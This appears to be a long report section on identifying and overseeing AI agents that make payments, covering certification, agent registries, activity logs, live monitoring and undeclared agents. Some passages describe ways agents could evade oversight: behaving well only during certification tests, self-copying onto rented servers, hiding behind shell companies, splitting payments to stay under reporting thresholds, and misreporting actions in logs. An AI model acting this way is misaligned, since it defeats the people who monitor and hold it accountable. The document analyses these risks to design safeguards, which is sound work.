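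The same could happen with a KYA certificate if it were optional and brought privileges, such as fewer blocked orders. A fraudulent deployer would be keen to have one, while a famous company might manage without. Making the certificate compulsory would weaken the effect, since honest deployers would have to apply too, but it would not make the tests stricter. A card network that earns a fee on each payment has some reason to be lenient in admitting agents, although it also suffers if fraud drives customers away.

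Unlike a website, a capable agent might recognise a certification test and behave well only while it lasted. The conduct check therefore matters more than the initial certificate, which makes the link between monitoring and certification in the Ant, Mastercard and Visa plan important. TRUSTe also promised regular rechecks, so a promise alone is weak evidence that they will happen. The three companies could make their promise more credible by publishing how many agents fail the first assessment and how many later lose their certificates.

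## Registries that link agents to accountable people and companies

A certificate showing that officebuyer-3 passed its tests doesn't identify whom a shop should call when the agent misbehaves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, uses the term *identity binding* for connecting an agent to a legally recognised person or organisation. Somebody first authenticates the identity, for example by checking the firm's registration papers, and then links it to an agent, an instance or a particular action. Car registration works similarly, with the number plate as the link.

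The firm's bank has already taken the first step through its KYC checks, but nothing connects the office agent to the payments it makes from the firm's account. With a crypto wallet, the public ledger links every payment to the wallet's address, but often nobody has checked who is behind it.

The identity can stay private. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when a court asks, as internet providers do with their customers' details. Alternatively, the shop could learn only that some real person is responsible. An agent can also have links to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the employer and an insurer that has agreed to cover its mistakes.

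### Lists of agents, wallets and operators

A registry could list agents and the party responsible for each. It could list wallets, with one entry per payment address. Or it could list operators, the people and companies responsible for agents, and leave them to prove which agents are theirs.

Whether a registry lists wallets, agents or operators affects how easily someone can look up a payment. A stablecoin transfer already includes the payer's address, so a list of wallets would work without any change to the payment. A list of agents is useful only if the payment carries an agent identifier, and a list of operators only if the agent can present signed proof of whom it works for. But a list of operators would stay accurate longest, because companies change less often than their agents and wallets.

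### Registration as a legal duty

Denton's proposal for mandatory registration of agent-controlled wallets is the one closest to payments. Denton names consumer regulators as possible overseers but does not specify who would enrol a wallet, what proof they would need or who could search the registry. Presumably the principal would enrol the wallet, and banks and exchanges would refuse to deal with wallets that the regulator had removed from the registry.

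Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, treats registration as something markets have always needed. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that men in ancient Athens had to register as citizens before they could own land or enforce contracts in court, and that companies today must register before they can sue. The paper discusses a rule under which any agent that entered a contract or transaction would have to be on a list that named a person or organisation legally accountable for everything it did. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) also proposes registration and identification regimes for autonomous agents. An article in AI Frontiers makes a similar case, drawing on a workshop that Hadfield hosted with the Center for AI Safety in August 2026.

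A registry can identify the accountable party without making that party pay for harm the agent causes. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for events they could not foresee or prevent. A principal is also usually liable only for what an agent did within the authority it had or appeared to have. If the office agent rented servers for a copy of itself, the firm could raise both defences, so the rule would also need new liability law. Hadfield and Koh describe an alternative in which agents become legal persons with their own assets, which a court could seize.

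*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) combines the two ideas by proposing a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or *A-corp*, which people would own and AI agents would run. The A-corp would hold the money and sign the contracts. A national registry would list operators, recording each A-corp's human owners and public keys. Whoever held the A-corp's master key could give other agents narrower permissions and later revoke those permissions.

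The office agent might have permission to spend $500 a month on supplies. The shop would check the agent's signature against the registry in a fraction of a second, and could see the spending limit if the registry published it. The shop wouldn't normally learn who owned the A-corp, but investigators could find out, much as they can ask a card issuer to name a cardholder.

Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary registration to fall short, because a buyer and a seller may both prefer anonymity, and other sellers would rather not investigate their buyers. They would eventually require registration for agents that take significant economic actions, and require businesses to check for it. A seller that failed to check might share liability for any harm. The duty to check matters more than the duty to register, since a misaligned agent has little reason to obey a registration law. But a seller can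 check only the buyers it recognises as agents.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach relies more on incentives. The lowest of three tiers would give an agent a unique identifier. The middle tier would record details such as the agent's function and responsible deployer, and would reward the deployer with some protection from liability. According to Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the top tier would add a surety bond, money set aside in advance to pay for harm. The bond would help a victim if the deployer couldn't be found or was bankrupt.

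### GLEIF's mandates for agents

A global list of operators already exists in the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system, which gives each registered company or other organisation a 20-character code. Anyone can use the code to look up the organisation's name and address. GLEIF, which oversees the system, also has a digital version called the vLEI, with which an organisation can prove who holds a particular role in it. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes *Agent Mandate Credentials*, which would extend this chain from organisations and the people in those roles to agents.

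Suppose the office-supplies firm has an LEI, and its finance chief holds a vLEI credential for that role. The finance chief signs a mandate stating what the office agent may do, how much it may spend, with whom and until when. The agent sends the mandate and the chain of credentials behind it to the payment provider with its $240 instruction. The provider checks the firm's identity, the finance chief's role and the mandate's limits, and confirms that nobody has revoked it. Unlike the mandates described earlier, this one would prove that its signer had a role at the firm.

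GLEIF argues that registering an agent's authority is more practical than registering the agent itself, because the industry may take years to agree on what counts as the same agent. GLEIF would benefit if agents needed LEIs, but its argument is sound, given how often agents change. The proposal suits companies better than consumers, because private individuals can't get LEIs.

The credential is still a design. GLEIF has not defined its exact format, and payment providers have no standard interface for checking it. Revocation is also a problem because fetching current records is slow. A computer that has recently stored the necessary keys and revocation records can check a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond, but fetching everything afresh takes several seconds. GLEIF estimates that in a consumer market with 28 million agent transactions a day, fresh checks could need thousands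 of servers, while checks against stored records would need less than one. Providers would therefore rely on stored records, and an agent could keep making payments after the firm cancelled its mandate, until those records were updated.

### ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, in use since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone with a wallet can create an entry. The entry is a numbered digital token that its owner can transfer. It points to a file, usually stored elsewhere, that describes the agent's services and lists the web addresses where others can reach it. A separate field names the wallet where the agent receives money. Changing that wallet requires a signature from the new one, and transferring the entry clears the field.

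ERC-8004's rules prove who controls a wallet, but nobody authenticates a legal identity. The standard therefore provides the link in identity binding without the authentication that should come first. The wallet field also isn't a reliable way to trace purchases, because an agent may spend from a different wallet.

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 in all. Only 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid file and a working service address, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. More than half of the Ethereum entries pointed to no file at all. Bulk registration explains part of this, since 446 transactions created nearly half of Ethereum's entries, up to 182 at a time. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base.

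Ownership looked much more even on BNB Smart Chain, where the top 1% held 12.1%. That doesn't show that more people were involved, because one person can use thousands of wallets. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey since updated with newer data, reports many wallets with one agent each. It describes this pattern as consistent with *airdrop farming*, in which people create many accounts hoping to receive free tokens. By 1 September 2026, the survey had counted 530,266 entries on 16 blockchains, including 324,450 on BNB Smart Chain. The growth since May is therefore poor evidence that more agents are at work.

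ERC-8004 also has a registry of reviews, which might have compensated for the lack of identity checks. Owners can't review an agent from the wallet that owns it, but they can use another wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. Without their reviews, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no valid feedback. Manipulating a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on these blockchains.

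The standard is meant to help agents from different organisations find and assess each other, so it would be unfair to criticise it for failing to identify defendants. But the results show what happens to a list that costs almost nothing to join and has no registrar. In the comparison of the five designs below, some details of Denton's proposal and of Hadfield and Koh's are inferences, because neither is a full design.

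| | Entry | Who enrols | Who verifies | Who can query | How an entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wallet registration** (Denton) | Wallet | Probably the principal | Perhaps a consumer regulator | Not specified | Probably the regulator strikes it off |
| **Agent registration** (Hadfield and Koh) | Agent | Probably the accountable party | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| **A-corp** (Arbel and colleagues) | Company run by agents | Its human owners | The state or an authority it appoints | Trading partners for keys; investigators for owners | The keyholder cancels a permission, or the A-corp is dissolved |
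| **Agent Mandate Credential** (GLEIF) | Organisation, with a mandate for each agent | The organisation, then an authorised officer | Approved issuers for the organisation; the payment provider for the mandate | Anyone for the organisation; the payment provider for the mandate | The officer revokes the mandate |
| **ERC-8004** (Xiong and colleagues) | Agent | Anyone with a wallet | Nobody | Anyone | No registrar can cancel it; the owner can edit or transfer it |

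### Sub-agents, dead principals, shells and copies

The A-corp handles **sub-agents** best. The office agent can ask a sub-agent to buy the toner and give it permission for one purchase of up to $250. The shop sees that the permission comes from a registered A-corp and doesn't need to know how many agents were involved. The law would treat the purchase as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp couldn't avoid paying by blaming the sub-agent. GLEIF has not decided whether an agent may pass on part of its mandate or whether a person must issue a new one each time. Under ERC-8004, a sub-agent might have no entry, or one with no visible link to the office agent's.

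The second case is an agent whose **principal has died or dissolved**. If a sole trader dies, the bank will normally restrict the account once it learns of the death. But an agent with its own stablecoin wallet can keep spending, and its registry entry will name a dead person until somebody corrects it. If the principal was a company, its LEI record should eventually show that it has closed. But LEI records come up for renewal only once a year, so a short expiry date on the mandate would protect better. An A-corp would outlive its owner as other companies do, and the heirs might not know they had inherited a business run by software. An ERC-8004 entry would not change, and if the agent held the wallet's key, it would control its own entry.

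Someone who wanted to hide behind the office agent could set up a **shell company**, one with no real business or assets, and register the agent to it. The registration would pass every check, but a victim who followed the link would find a company with an address and no money. Hadfield and Koh's rule would allow this because it accepts an organisation as the accountable party. Arbel and colleagues require human owners, but would normally limit those owners' losses to their stake in the A-corp. They rely on courts to *pierce the veil*, making owners pay personally when they have given a company too little money or used it for fraud, which works only if the court can find the real owner.

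If the office agent is **copied to a new machine** along with its private key, the copy can sign as the original, and no registry can tell the two apart. The firm could cancel the key, but that would stop the original from signing too. Keeping the key in a chip from which it can't be extracted would prevent this, and the copy would then need its own credentials. But a valid key wouldn't prove that the agent using it was still running the software the firm had approved. GLEIF lists this as an unsolved problem.

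Arbel and colleagues think that a copy without an A-corp would be "effectively unbanked" and would struggle to buy computing time. Blycha and colleagues would require a new entry for every copy, linked to the original, and have participating businesses refuse any copy without one. Their design uses protocols from the company Nooriam. They acknowledge that it wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a device and running there. They cite an October 2026 study by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials, after the researchers had made the break-in trivially easy.

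### Company ownership registers

Governments have spent a decade trying to identify who controls shell companies, and their experience is the best available evidence on whether an agent registry would reveal who controls an agent. Since 2016, most British companies have had to name anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes or controls them in some other way. For years Companies House, which runs the register, published what companies sent it with very little checking. The campaign group Global Witness searched the data in 2018 and found thousands of listed owners under the age of two.

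In November 2025, Britain began requiring directors and controlling owners to verify their identities. This should remove the toddlers from the register, but not *nominees*, real people who lend their names to someone else. A nominee can honestly pass an identity check because only the claim that the nominee is in control is false. An agent registry would have the same weakness, since a passport check can establish that the named operator exists but not that the agent takes its instructions from that person.

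The firms that set up companies for clients are often no stricter. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of these firms around the world to ask for an untraceable company. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. An AI agent could send the same emails, so a misaligned agent with some money might be able to buy a company to serve as its principal.

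The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, which expected reports from more than 30 million of them. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving the duty only on foreign companies registered to do business there. American banks still have to ask business customers who owns them, but a registry that accepted an American company as the party accountable for an agent could no longer rely on a federal record of the company's owners. A legal duty to register agents could be just as easy to reverse, particularly if small businesses found it a burden.

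In the European Union, the dispute was over who could see company ownership registers. A 2018 directive opened them to the general public. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck that provision down in a case from Luxembourg, ruling that it interfered with privacy and data protection more than was strictly necessary. Several countries closed their registers to the public within weeks. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime.

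An agent registry that showed every shop the name of the person behind each agent could face the same challenge in Europe. Designs that keep the name with an intermediary, as Chan and colleagues suggest and the A-corp registry would do, are less vulnerable to that challenge, but they let fewer people spot mistakes. Global Witness found the infant owners because anyone could download the British data.

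Even an inaccurate register can help investigators. A nominee who appears behind hundreds of companies is a lead, and a single operator whose hundreds of agents all began renting servers in the same week would be another. A registry could link an agent to the firm that owns it if that firm is an ordinary one with an ordinary bank account, but for an agent behind a shell company, it might provide only the name of a nominee who has never heard of the agent.

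## Activity logs and live monitoring

If the office agent orders the same toner forty times, the shop might be able to use a registry to find out which firm to call. To work out why it happened, somebody needs an *activity log*, a stored record of the agent's inputs and actions. *Live monitoring* means checking those actions as they happen, usually with another program that can flag or stop them.

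Live monitoring doesn't have to store anything. Chan and colleagues give the example of a messaging app, where a filter can delete a harmful message at once whether or not the company keeps chat histories. But the filter has to act immediately, so live monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted tools. Logs let investigators find out months later what went wrong.

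### Three records of one purchase

The deployer can keep the fullest record of the $240 order. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers logs of an agent's whole run, of each call to a model or tool, and of exchanges with other systems. Some logs also include the reasoning the model writes as it works.

| | Can record | Usually lacks | Last chance to stop the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
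| **Deployer** | The firm's request, the pages the agent read, each tool it used, the order it sent | Whether the money moved, and any later refund | Before the agent submits the order |
| **Shop** | The items, the price, the approval of the payment, the delivery | The firm's request and the agent's orders elsewhere | Before the boxes leave |
| **Firm's bank** | The amount, the payee, the final charge, any refund or dispute | The firm's request and the items | Before it approves the payment |

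The deployer's log of the purchase ends with the shop's confirmation page. If the shop then charges $260 by mistake, the log will still show $240. The bank's records show how much the shop took, but to compare that with the firm's request, someone has to match entries in different companies' records. This is easy only if both sets of records contain the same agent identifier or order number. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the failure to join such records a "broken attribution chain". Gong considers the link between instruction and action harder for a regulator to observe than the payment.

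Paying in stablecoins makes the bank's part of the record public, but the rest is still missing. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, examined 1,700 recent transactions on Base from addresses associated with x402 facilitators. In 1,193 of them, a payer had signed an approval for a stablecoin transfer and the transfer had succeeded. The ledger showed the addresses, the amount and how long the approval was valid, but not who had authorised the agent, what the payer wanted or whether the seller delivered it.

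### Thresholds, pauses and retention

Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that live monitoring could flag agents that gain significant influence over their surroundings. Signs would include a transaction above a set amount, heavy use of computing power, or a large number of sub-agents. None of these is harmful in itself, but a failure does more damage when the agent commands more resources. The deployer could pause a flagged agent until it confirmed that the user approved, much as banks freeze an account when they suspect fraud. The user could ask for a person to review the decision.

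Suppose the threshold is $1,000 and the office agent tries to buy a $3,000 printer. The deployer's software holds the order until the office manager confirms it. The $240 order goes through without a pause, and so does a $50 server, unless the deployer also has a rule about computing time or keeps a running total.

How well a pause works also depends on the person who responds to it. Reid and colleagues recommend human approval for purchases above a certain value, though they acknowledge that this slows the system down. They warn that people who receive too many requests start to approve them by reflex. To counter this, they propose adding known bad requests to the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

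They also describe a case in which the timing of the check matters more than the threshold. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A monitor that checked the limit again just before the purchase would have stopped it.

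Chan and colleagues suggest matching the level of detail in logs to the risk. A deployer might keep only summaries or samples of routine work, while a regulator could require a full record of an agent in a high-risk setting. The office agent's deployer could log payments in full and summarise the searches that led to them. However, someone has to grade the risk in advance. If the agent spent a week comparing server prices before it rented one, the best evidence of its intentions would be in the searches the deployer had summarised.

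Logs may also have to outlast the agent. Chan and colleagues point out that harm can appear long after an agent has stopped running, and that a user can start a new agent with the old one's instructions and memory. An investigator would then need to read both agents' logs together. If the deployer treats each order as a new instance, an instance that rented a server in March will have ended long before August, but the server may still be running then.

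### Large-trader reporting

Chan and colleagues cite the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, as a precedent for collecting identifying information above a threshold. Part of the CFTC's job is to notice when a single trader has built up a large share of a market. Exchanges report the combined positions of each broker's customers, but these totals could conceal one trader with large positions at several brokers.

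Brokers send the CFTC a daily report on every customer whose position, the number of contracts held when the market closes, reaches a set level. If a customer reaches that level in any one delivery month, the broker reports the customer's entire position in that commodity, across all delivery months. The broker also files a form identifying the account's owner and whoever controls the trading, and the CFTC can ask the trader for more information. CFTC staff use the forms to combine the positions of related accounts, and they check brokers' reports against the exchanges' totals. The law generally forbids the CFTC to publish an individual's positions, so it publishes weekly aggregates.

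The CFTC's threshold applies to a trader's accumulated position, so a thousand small trades can trigger it as easily as a single large trade. This would be a better model for agents than a threshold for single transactions. A bank could report any principal whose agents had spent more than, say, $5,000 on computing time in a month.

An agent could still stay below the reporting level by using several banks. If it spent $6,000 on servers in 120 payments of $50, spread evenly over accounts at three banks, each bank would see only $2,000 and none would report it. The CFTC has the same problem, because each broker applies the reporting level to its own customers. The CFTC can demand information directly from a trader who seems to be using several brokers, but it rarely does, and it first needs a reason to suspect that trader.

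Payments would also be harder to report than futures, which are standard contracts that trade on a limited number of exchanges. Even futures reporting takes years to change. The CFTC introduced a new report format in April 2024, and brokers have until July 2027 to adopt it, according to CME Group's *Position Reporting Under CFTC Part 17*.

### Evidence envelopes and execution chains

Several designs from 2026 would put the reasons for a payment and the proof of it in one record. Gong proposes an *evidence envelope* for agent payments. For the toner purchase, it would contain the manager's mandate, the budget, the version of the firm's spending rules in force, the shop's identity and quote, the payment record, proof of delivery and the outcome of any human review. The envelope could stay private, but the firm would have to be able to reconstruct it for an auditor or regulator.

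Gong and colleagues have built a prototype that creates a similar record, with 13 fields, and separates the agent from the software that authorises payments. They ran it on 48 invented cases, 36 of which were attempts to complete an unauthorised action, for instance by changing the recipient after the check. The prototype blocked all 36. A simpler design, with checks in the software that ran the agent, allowed 20, and a design with no independent check allowed all of them. The prototype also filled in every field of its record, compared with about half and two-fifths for the other designs. These results show that the mechanism works as specified, but the test used no live language model, and a completed field can still contain a false statement.

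De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, use the name "Evidence Envelope" for something broader, a collection of evidence about whether an agent did its job. The agent assembles it, but outsiders can add items such as receipts directly. Each item has a reliability grade. The parties agree on a minimum grade beforehand, and no significant payment may rely on evidence below it. This is meant for cases where the authorisation and the payment are both valid but the agent bought the wrong thing, such as toner for a printer the firm doesn't own. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a signed mandate doesn't show that the basket matched the person's request, so it doesn't settle such cases.

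An agent or deployer that fills in the envelope can also leave things out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that a month in which the agent behaved and a month in which it made one unrecorded payment could produce identical logs, so an auditor who relies only on the logs must reach the same verdict on both. The auditor needs a second record from someone the deployer doesn't control.

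The bank already keeps its own record of an agent's payments. If it lists 41 payments from the agent's card and the deployer's log contains 40, someone has to explain the missing one. Because neither the agent nor its deployer can edit the bank's list, this comparison is one of the best reasons to connect the two kinds of record. It works well only if the agent has its own card, since an employee might have made an extra payment on a company card.

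*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar comparison inside the computer. The agent writes an account of its steps and its reasons for them, while three separate programs record the tools it calls, the commands it runs and the files it changes. Another program scores how well the account matches the recordings. A low score could reveal an agent that misreports its actions, but the agent's reasons remain unconfirmed even when the score is high. Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it actually follows, though they still consider reading it one of the best ways to look for misalignment.

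*Execution-chain logging* extends the record to every agent that worked on a task, including their actions, the messages they used to hand off work and their intermediate results. If the office agent asked a sub-agent to choose the shop, the log would show which of them picked the wrong one. When the agents belong to different companies, Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign its part of a shared log, which would commit the company to its account of events.

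Execution-chain logging is the closest of these designs to ordinary practice. According to Reid and colleagues, AIUC-1, a private standard for companies that deploy AI agents, requires it. The payment envelopes are still proposals, and Gong writes that no common format for the evidence has emerged. *TessIndex* (2026) describes a database that would store AP2 mandates with transaction references and proof of the agent's work. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident record of an agent's whole sequence of actions.

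*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the chain of hashes. It is an individual's draft that the IETF, which sets many internet standards, has not adopted. A later version of the draft states that no standard exists for how agents should log their activities.

### What the law requires

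The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on logs, but they don't apply yet and probably won't cover the office agent when they do. Article 12 requires *high-risk* AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 26* explains that organisations using such systems must keep the logs for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya quotes text limiting this to logs "under their control", so a firm whose deployer holds the logs may have no logs to keep.

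These duties were due to start in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers have moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. The listed uses include recruitment and checks on a person's creditworthiness, according to the law firm Cobalt, but they don't include buying toner.

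Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't explicitly require tamper-proof logs. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* warns that a company could struggle to convince a regulator that nobody had altered an ordinary log. Financial firms can keep their AI logs with the records they already maintain under financial law.

Banks have to keep payment records for much longer, generally five years under rules against money laundering in the United States and the European Union. An investigator who looked into the rented server after a year would find the $50 payment at the bank, but the deployer could lawfully have deleted the log needed to explain it.

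### Cost, confidentiality and timing

Storage cost is a weak objection to keeping logs of purchases like the toner. A log with a hundred screenshots might take up 100 megabytes. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing it for six months would cost about 1.2 cents. That is negligible for a $240 purchase, but it is about a twelfth of a 14-cent stablecoin payment, so logs of tiny payments would have to leave out the screenshots. Having people read the logs would cost far more than storing them.

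Promises of confidentiality are a harder obstacle to logging. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found that cloud companies were offering some business customers language models with no logging of inputs or outputs. Some of these offers still included live monitoring for abuse, and Google's kept logs for 72 hours. A deployer that monitored live but kept no logs could stop a forbidden purchase as it happened but couldn't investigate one it had missed. As a compromise, the customer could keep the log and the deployer could keep only its hash, which would expose any later change to the log. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests removing sensitive details, limiting how long companies keep records, or storing summaries. These measures would also reduce the risk of surveillance, but each removes something an investigator might need.

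The most serious objection is that logs mainly help after the damage is done. A perfect record of the server rental is of little use if nobody reads it until the agent's copy has moved elsewhere. The sooner someone checks a log, the more warning it gives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that deployers run automatic alerts on their audit data. If the firm's bank and the deployer compared records every night, they might find the $50 payment the next morning, when the cloud company could perhaps still shut down the server. Chan and colleagues also expect logs to reveal new kinds of behaviour that live monitoring can then look for. The deployer could then block every server rental by an agent that buys stationery, but the first rental would already have gone through.

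## Undeclared agents and the limits of coverage

An overnight comparison of records could catch the office agent's $50 server only because its deployer kept a log and the bank knew which payments the agent had made. If an employee had asked a browser assistant to do the restocking instead, the bank would have one more card payment from the firm and no log to compare it with.

An *undeclared agent* is one that, for whatever reason, transacts without any identifier. It usually uses credentials that a bank or shop issued to a person. The same agent might sign its requests to one shop but look like any other customer to another that doesn't check signatures.

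The main objection to the feasibility of the measures described so far is that some agents will go undeclared. A deployer has to attach the identifier, a principal has to sign the mandate, and someone has to register the agent and keep the log. The measures therefore cover only people and companies that take part, and those with something to hide have the least reason to do so. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, though not all of it. They gave no figure, and a reliable one would require a count of undeclared agents, which nobody can observe.

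### Where undeclared agents come from

Many agents work in a person's own browser, logged in to that person's accounts. One example is the shopping assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a court's description of how it works. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads a shop's pages as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact the shop's servers.

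The shop and the card issuer see what looks like the customer's own purchase. Perplexity knows that its assistant is making the purchase and could attach an identifier, so the deployer largely decides whether such an agent goes undeclared.

Agents that users run themselves may have no deployer to make that decision. People can download a model and run it on their own computer or a rented one, or build an agent from several companies' systems. If one company's model reads the shop's pages and another's plans the purchase, both companies may be unaware that they are supplying part of an agent.

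Chan and colleagues gave two reasons to expect most activity to go through deployers: the most capable models were available only that way, and using a deployer can be more convenient than running a system oneself. The first reason is weak for everyday purchases such as toner, which don't require the most capable model. Chan and colleagues also suggested that companies that rent out computers could watch for large deployments of agents, which use enough computing power to stand out, but a single agent on a laptop would go unnoticed.

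When users lend IDs or pass on purchases, the payment carries a valid identifier, but not that of the agent that benefits. Chan and colleagues think users may hesitate to lend an ID because a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. Passing on a purchase is less risky in this way, since the seller's record may end with the sale. Both practices distort any measure of coverage, because a bank would count the payment as identified.

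### How many agents identify themselves

The most detailed evidence comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| No clear public statement about how they behave on websites | 16 |
| Publish a stable name and internet addresses that let websites recognise them | 7 |
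| Produce web traffic that resembles a person's browser | 6 |
| Sign their web requests | 1 |

The agent that signs its requests is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. A signature is better evidence than a published name, which any program can copy.

The index is based on public documents and correspondence with developers, not on tests of how the agents behave, so some of the 21 may disclose what they are even though their developers haven't documented it. Thirteen of the 30 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents, and those platforms generally leave disclosure to the business. The index counts products, so it doesn't measure the share of purchases made by undeclared agents. It also covers only well-known products that need little configuration, which leaves out most agents that people build for themselves.

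Declaring an agent has since become easier. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* describes Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard for signed web requests like those in Visa's protocol. In July 2026, according to PPC Land, Cloudflare began to classify agents that act for a person separately from programs that collect pages for search engines or AI training. Websites can use this category to treat agents differently from other bots, but they could also use it to block all agents. A deployer that expects to be blocked has a reason not to declare its agent.

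### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon has tried to require AI agents to identify themselves when shopping in its store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of taking steps to conceal Comet's activity there and of ignoring several requests to stop. It sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking) and a similar California law. According to Payments Dive, Perplexity responded that Amazon was denying customers the right to have an assistant act for them.

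Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that in March a federal court temporarily barred Comet's agent from making purchases on Amazon. A week later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put the order on hold, then overturned it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. As Rijo explains, the hacking law applies to a person who intentionally gains access without permission, and the judges treated Comet's assistant as a tool. They concluded that it was the customer who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. In their view, Perplexity had not entered Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the judges also wrote that a ban would "impair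 consumer choice". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

The court confined its decision to the facts before it and set no general principles for AI agents, as Retail Insight Network points out. The browser in this case runs on the customer's own machine, so a court might treat an agent that visits shops from its deployer's servers differently. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service.

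*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has now turned to those terms, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. As of that filing, the case was back in the district court, which had not decided whether Perplexity had to follow Amazon's disclosure rules.

Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says the agent can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

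The block shows that a large retailer can recognise at least some undeclared agents. It also suggests why deployers might avoid identifiers, since a labelled Muse would have been easier to block. Besides secrecy, Amazon objects that agents bypass the personalised suggestions on its pages, which an honest agent would also do. If shops use identifiers to exclude agents for commercial reasons, fewer agents will carry them, and banks will lose information they might have used to detect fraud or a misaligned agent.

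### Agent channels

Shops and banks could instead make it worthwhile for agents to identify themselves. An *agent channel* is an interface reserved for agents that lets a company see and manage their traffic separately. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues compare it to the guest network on a Wi-Fi router, which restricts what unfamiliar devices can do. The channel could be separate software or network equipment, perhaps with its own block of internet addresses.

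The office agent could use such a channel to request the shop's toner prices as structured data and submit an order without clicking through pages designed for people. The shop could respond faster and allow more requests than on its website. It could also require an identifier from everything that used the channel, which it can't do on a website where people shop. If a fault caused thousands of agents to flood the shop with orders, it could close the channel and keep serving people. A simpler interface also leaves attackers fewer places to hide instructions, though it doesn't eliminate prompt injection.

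In 2025, agents struggled with websites built for people, so an easier channel for declared agents would have attracted them. Chan and colleagues warned that year that this opportunity might not last. Comet and Muse now shop through ordinary pages, so a channel has to offer something more, such as higher limits or a promise not to block agents that follow the rules. If few agents used the channel, it would also reveal little, because most incidents would happen outside it.

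The channel's effect on honest people who run their own agents depends on which agents it admits. Suppose a freelance designer runs an agent on a laptop to order supplies. If the channel admits any agent that follows the rules, the designer gets better service. If it admits only agents from registered deployers, the designer has to use the ordinary website, which the shop may have slowed down to push agents into the channel.

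A company can create a rough version of an agent channel by watching how visitors behave. If a visitor moves through pages faster than people usually do, the company could monitor that visitor more closely or offer fewer functions. This requires no cooperation from the agent, but it would also affect people who use software to fill in forms, and it becomes less reliable as agents and people become harder to tell apart.

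### Rate limits and spending caps

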